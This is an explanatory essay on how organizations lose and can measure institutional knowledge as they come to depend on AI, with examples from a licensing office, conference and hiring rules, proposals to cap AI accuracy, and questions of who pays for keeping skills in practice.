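In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow welcomes the extra effort a recorded talk demands of people who generate papers with a few prompts, but warns that it could count against authors who are not native English speakers. A recorded talk is also a limited test, since a person can rehearse an explanation and nobody can interrupt with a question.

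The videos take considerable time to make and watch. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions before the videos were due, about twice as many as in earlier years. Watching every video once would take roughly 700 hours. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished talk for an earlier conference, although the new rules do not require polish.

Hiring committees can question candidates about their work in person. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty urging departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. The faculty also recommend testing how thoroughly the candidate understands these works, for instance in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, writes that many European institutions already judge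 candidates on about three papers of their choice.

It is too early to know whether either test works. But a client could try something similar with a consultancy by asking the person who signed a report to explain it without notes and answer questions about the rejected options.

### Measuring the loss

An organization can test its own staff in much the same way. The tests below measure different parts of institutional memory.

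| Test | How the licensing office could do it | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Timed work without AI | Officers decide several old cases with the model switched off | Ability to handle new kinds of case |
| Planted errors | Someone adds known mistakes to reports that are otherwise correct | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Asking why a rule exists | Officers explain 20 rules separately, without looking them up | Reasons that sound right but are invented |
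| Mapping who knows what | Officers name the colleague they would ask about each of ten subjects | Expertise in anything else |

Planted errors require a count of false alarms as well as catches, because an officer who flags every report will catch every mistake. The score that Gan and Gan use for reviewers combines the two:

d′ = z(share of faulty reports flagged) − z(share of sound reports flagged)

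Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. If two officers both catch 80% of the errors, one who wrongly flags 5% of sound reports scores 2.49, while one who wrongly flags 40% scores 1.09.

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound reports, at 15 minutes each, takes 50 hours, or about four hours for each of a dozen officers. It gives a usable score for the office but little information about any one officer. Gan and Gan also recommend testing the automated checker on the same reports, since a drop in its score would show that it had started to fail without anyone noticing.

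An organization can usefully count the rules that no one can explain. Rules that only one person can explain are also at risk. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues proposes a similar quarterly check for software, in which the team picks files that change often, identifies which of them AI wrote and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Someone has to compare the explanations with old files or ask a retired colleague, or confident guesses will count as knowledge.

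The office scores the map of who knows what by asking the colleagues named whether they know the subject. It can also record how many people an officer has to ask before she finds the right one.

Some signs take no extra work to collect, such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure, but they are harder to interpret because a slow recovery can have many causes. With any of the tests, the office should take a first measurement before it introduces the model. It should also report the results of people hired later separately, because the results of experienced staff may otherwise hide the fact that newcomers never learned the work.

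### Limits on AI accuracy and better pooling

MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the economists' paper on the knowledge-collapse model, describes a two-phase policy for whole societies drawn from that model. First, a temporary moratorium on AI agents would let people rebuild shared knowledge past the tipping point. Then a permanent cap would limit the accuracy of AI advice to the level that leaves people best off.

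The policy follows from the model, but there are serious objections to a cap:

- It would deliberately give people worse advice. A patient could suffer a preventable mistake today for the sake of knowledge that others might have in twenty years.
- Nobody knows the right level. It depends on how sharply people cut back on learning, which probably differs between medicine and bar licences.
- It would be difficult to enforce, since people can download models or use them from another country.
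- Nobody has shown that any real field has a tipping point, let alone that it has fallen below one. Without that evidence, the case for a moratorium is weak.

Making AI tools less accurate is also an indirect way to keep people learning, which is what matters in the model. A profession can instead require learning directly. MIT notes that AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it where learning is less sensitive to incentives, as in professions with mandatory training.

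Better pooling of human knowledge is easier to defend, because in the model it always leaves people better off. MIT's examples are public forums, professional networks and open repositories. Licensing offices in different cities could publish the reasons for their hardest decisions and what happened afterwards, so that each would learn from cases it never handled. But someone has to write and check those accounts, and forums decline when people ask an AI model instead. AI-written summaries would add little to the pool, so cities might have to pay officers for their time contributing.

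### Who would pay

An employer pays for practice now, but much of the benefit comes later and may go to the worker's next employer. The harm from missed errors may also fall on applicants and neighbours. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, an organization that bears all the harm from its errors keeps enough expertise to catch 50% of them when its automated checker fails. One that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less expertise and catches 23%.

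Competition makes it harder to keep knowledge in use. Suppose two consultancies produce equally good reports, but one has its juniors draft a fifth of them without AI and charges 5% more. A client who sees only the reports will choose the cheaper firm. Individuals face a similar pressure, which the MIT professor Eric So calls "AI gravity" in Stackpole's article *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back*. As it becomes harder to tell when colleagues are using AI, people find it harder to resist the demand for more output. He advises people to use AI as a tutor and spend some of the time it saves on developing skills. That is sensible, but an employee whose manager counts finished reports may not be free to do it.

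A rule that binds every competitor removes much of this disadvantage. For example, no power company can undercut another by letting its reactor operators go without practice. Customers then pay for the practice, but they also get the protection. Such rules make most sense where a failure would harm outsiders, and they should require tests of skill as well as hours of practice. Making organizations liable for more of the harm they cause would also give them a reason to pay for practice, but only if people can trace the harm back to them.

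Who should pay also depends on who can use the knowledge. A city should pay to keep the reasons behind its own licensing decisions. The case for sharing the cost through a professional body or public funding is stronger for skills that any employer could use.

### Knowledge not worth keeping

An organization that tried to preserve all its knowledge would lose most of the benefit of AI. Gan and Gan point out that an organization may need little or no human expertise in reserve if a second automated check would still work, if it could safely delay the decision, or if outside experts could arrive in time. Tavantzis and colleagues report similar advice from developers, who accept a shallow understanding of throwaway prototypes but want people to stay closely involved in code that handles payments or deletes data.

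The licensing office can let its officers forget how to search the paper index, format a report or calculate a standard fee. Software does these things reliably, and anyone can check the result. Software could probably handle simple renewals too, as long as somebody examines a random sample. The case for keeping officers in practice is strongest for decisions the office must justify to objectors, such as those on late-night applications on residential streets.

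Some knowledge is easy to store, but keeping staff practiced in it takes a lot of work. The method for calculating an unusual fee can stay in a file for years with a few worked examples, and an officer could relearn it in a day. If a skill would take a year to relearn and the decision that depends on it could not wait, the office needs someone who already has that skill.

Managers will sometimes give up the wrong skills, since a change in the law can make an obsolete skill necessary again. Before they let a skill go, they can ask the people who still have it to explain what it was for, work through a few cases on the record and name anyone else who knows it. That might take an afternoon, whereas the Finnish accountants needed about two years to relearn their skills.
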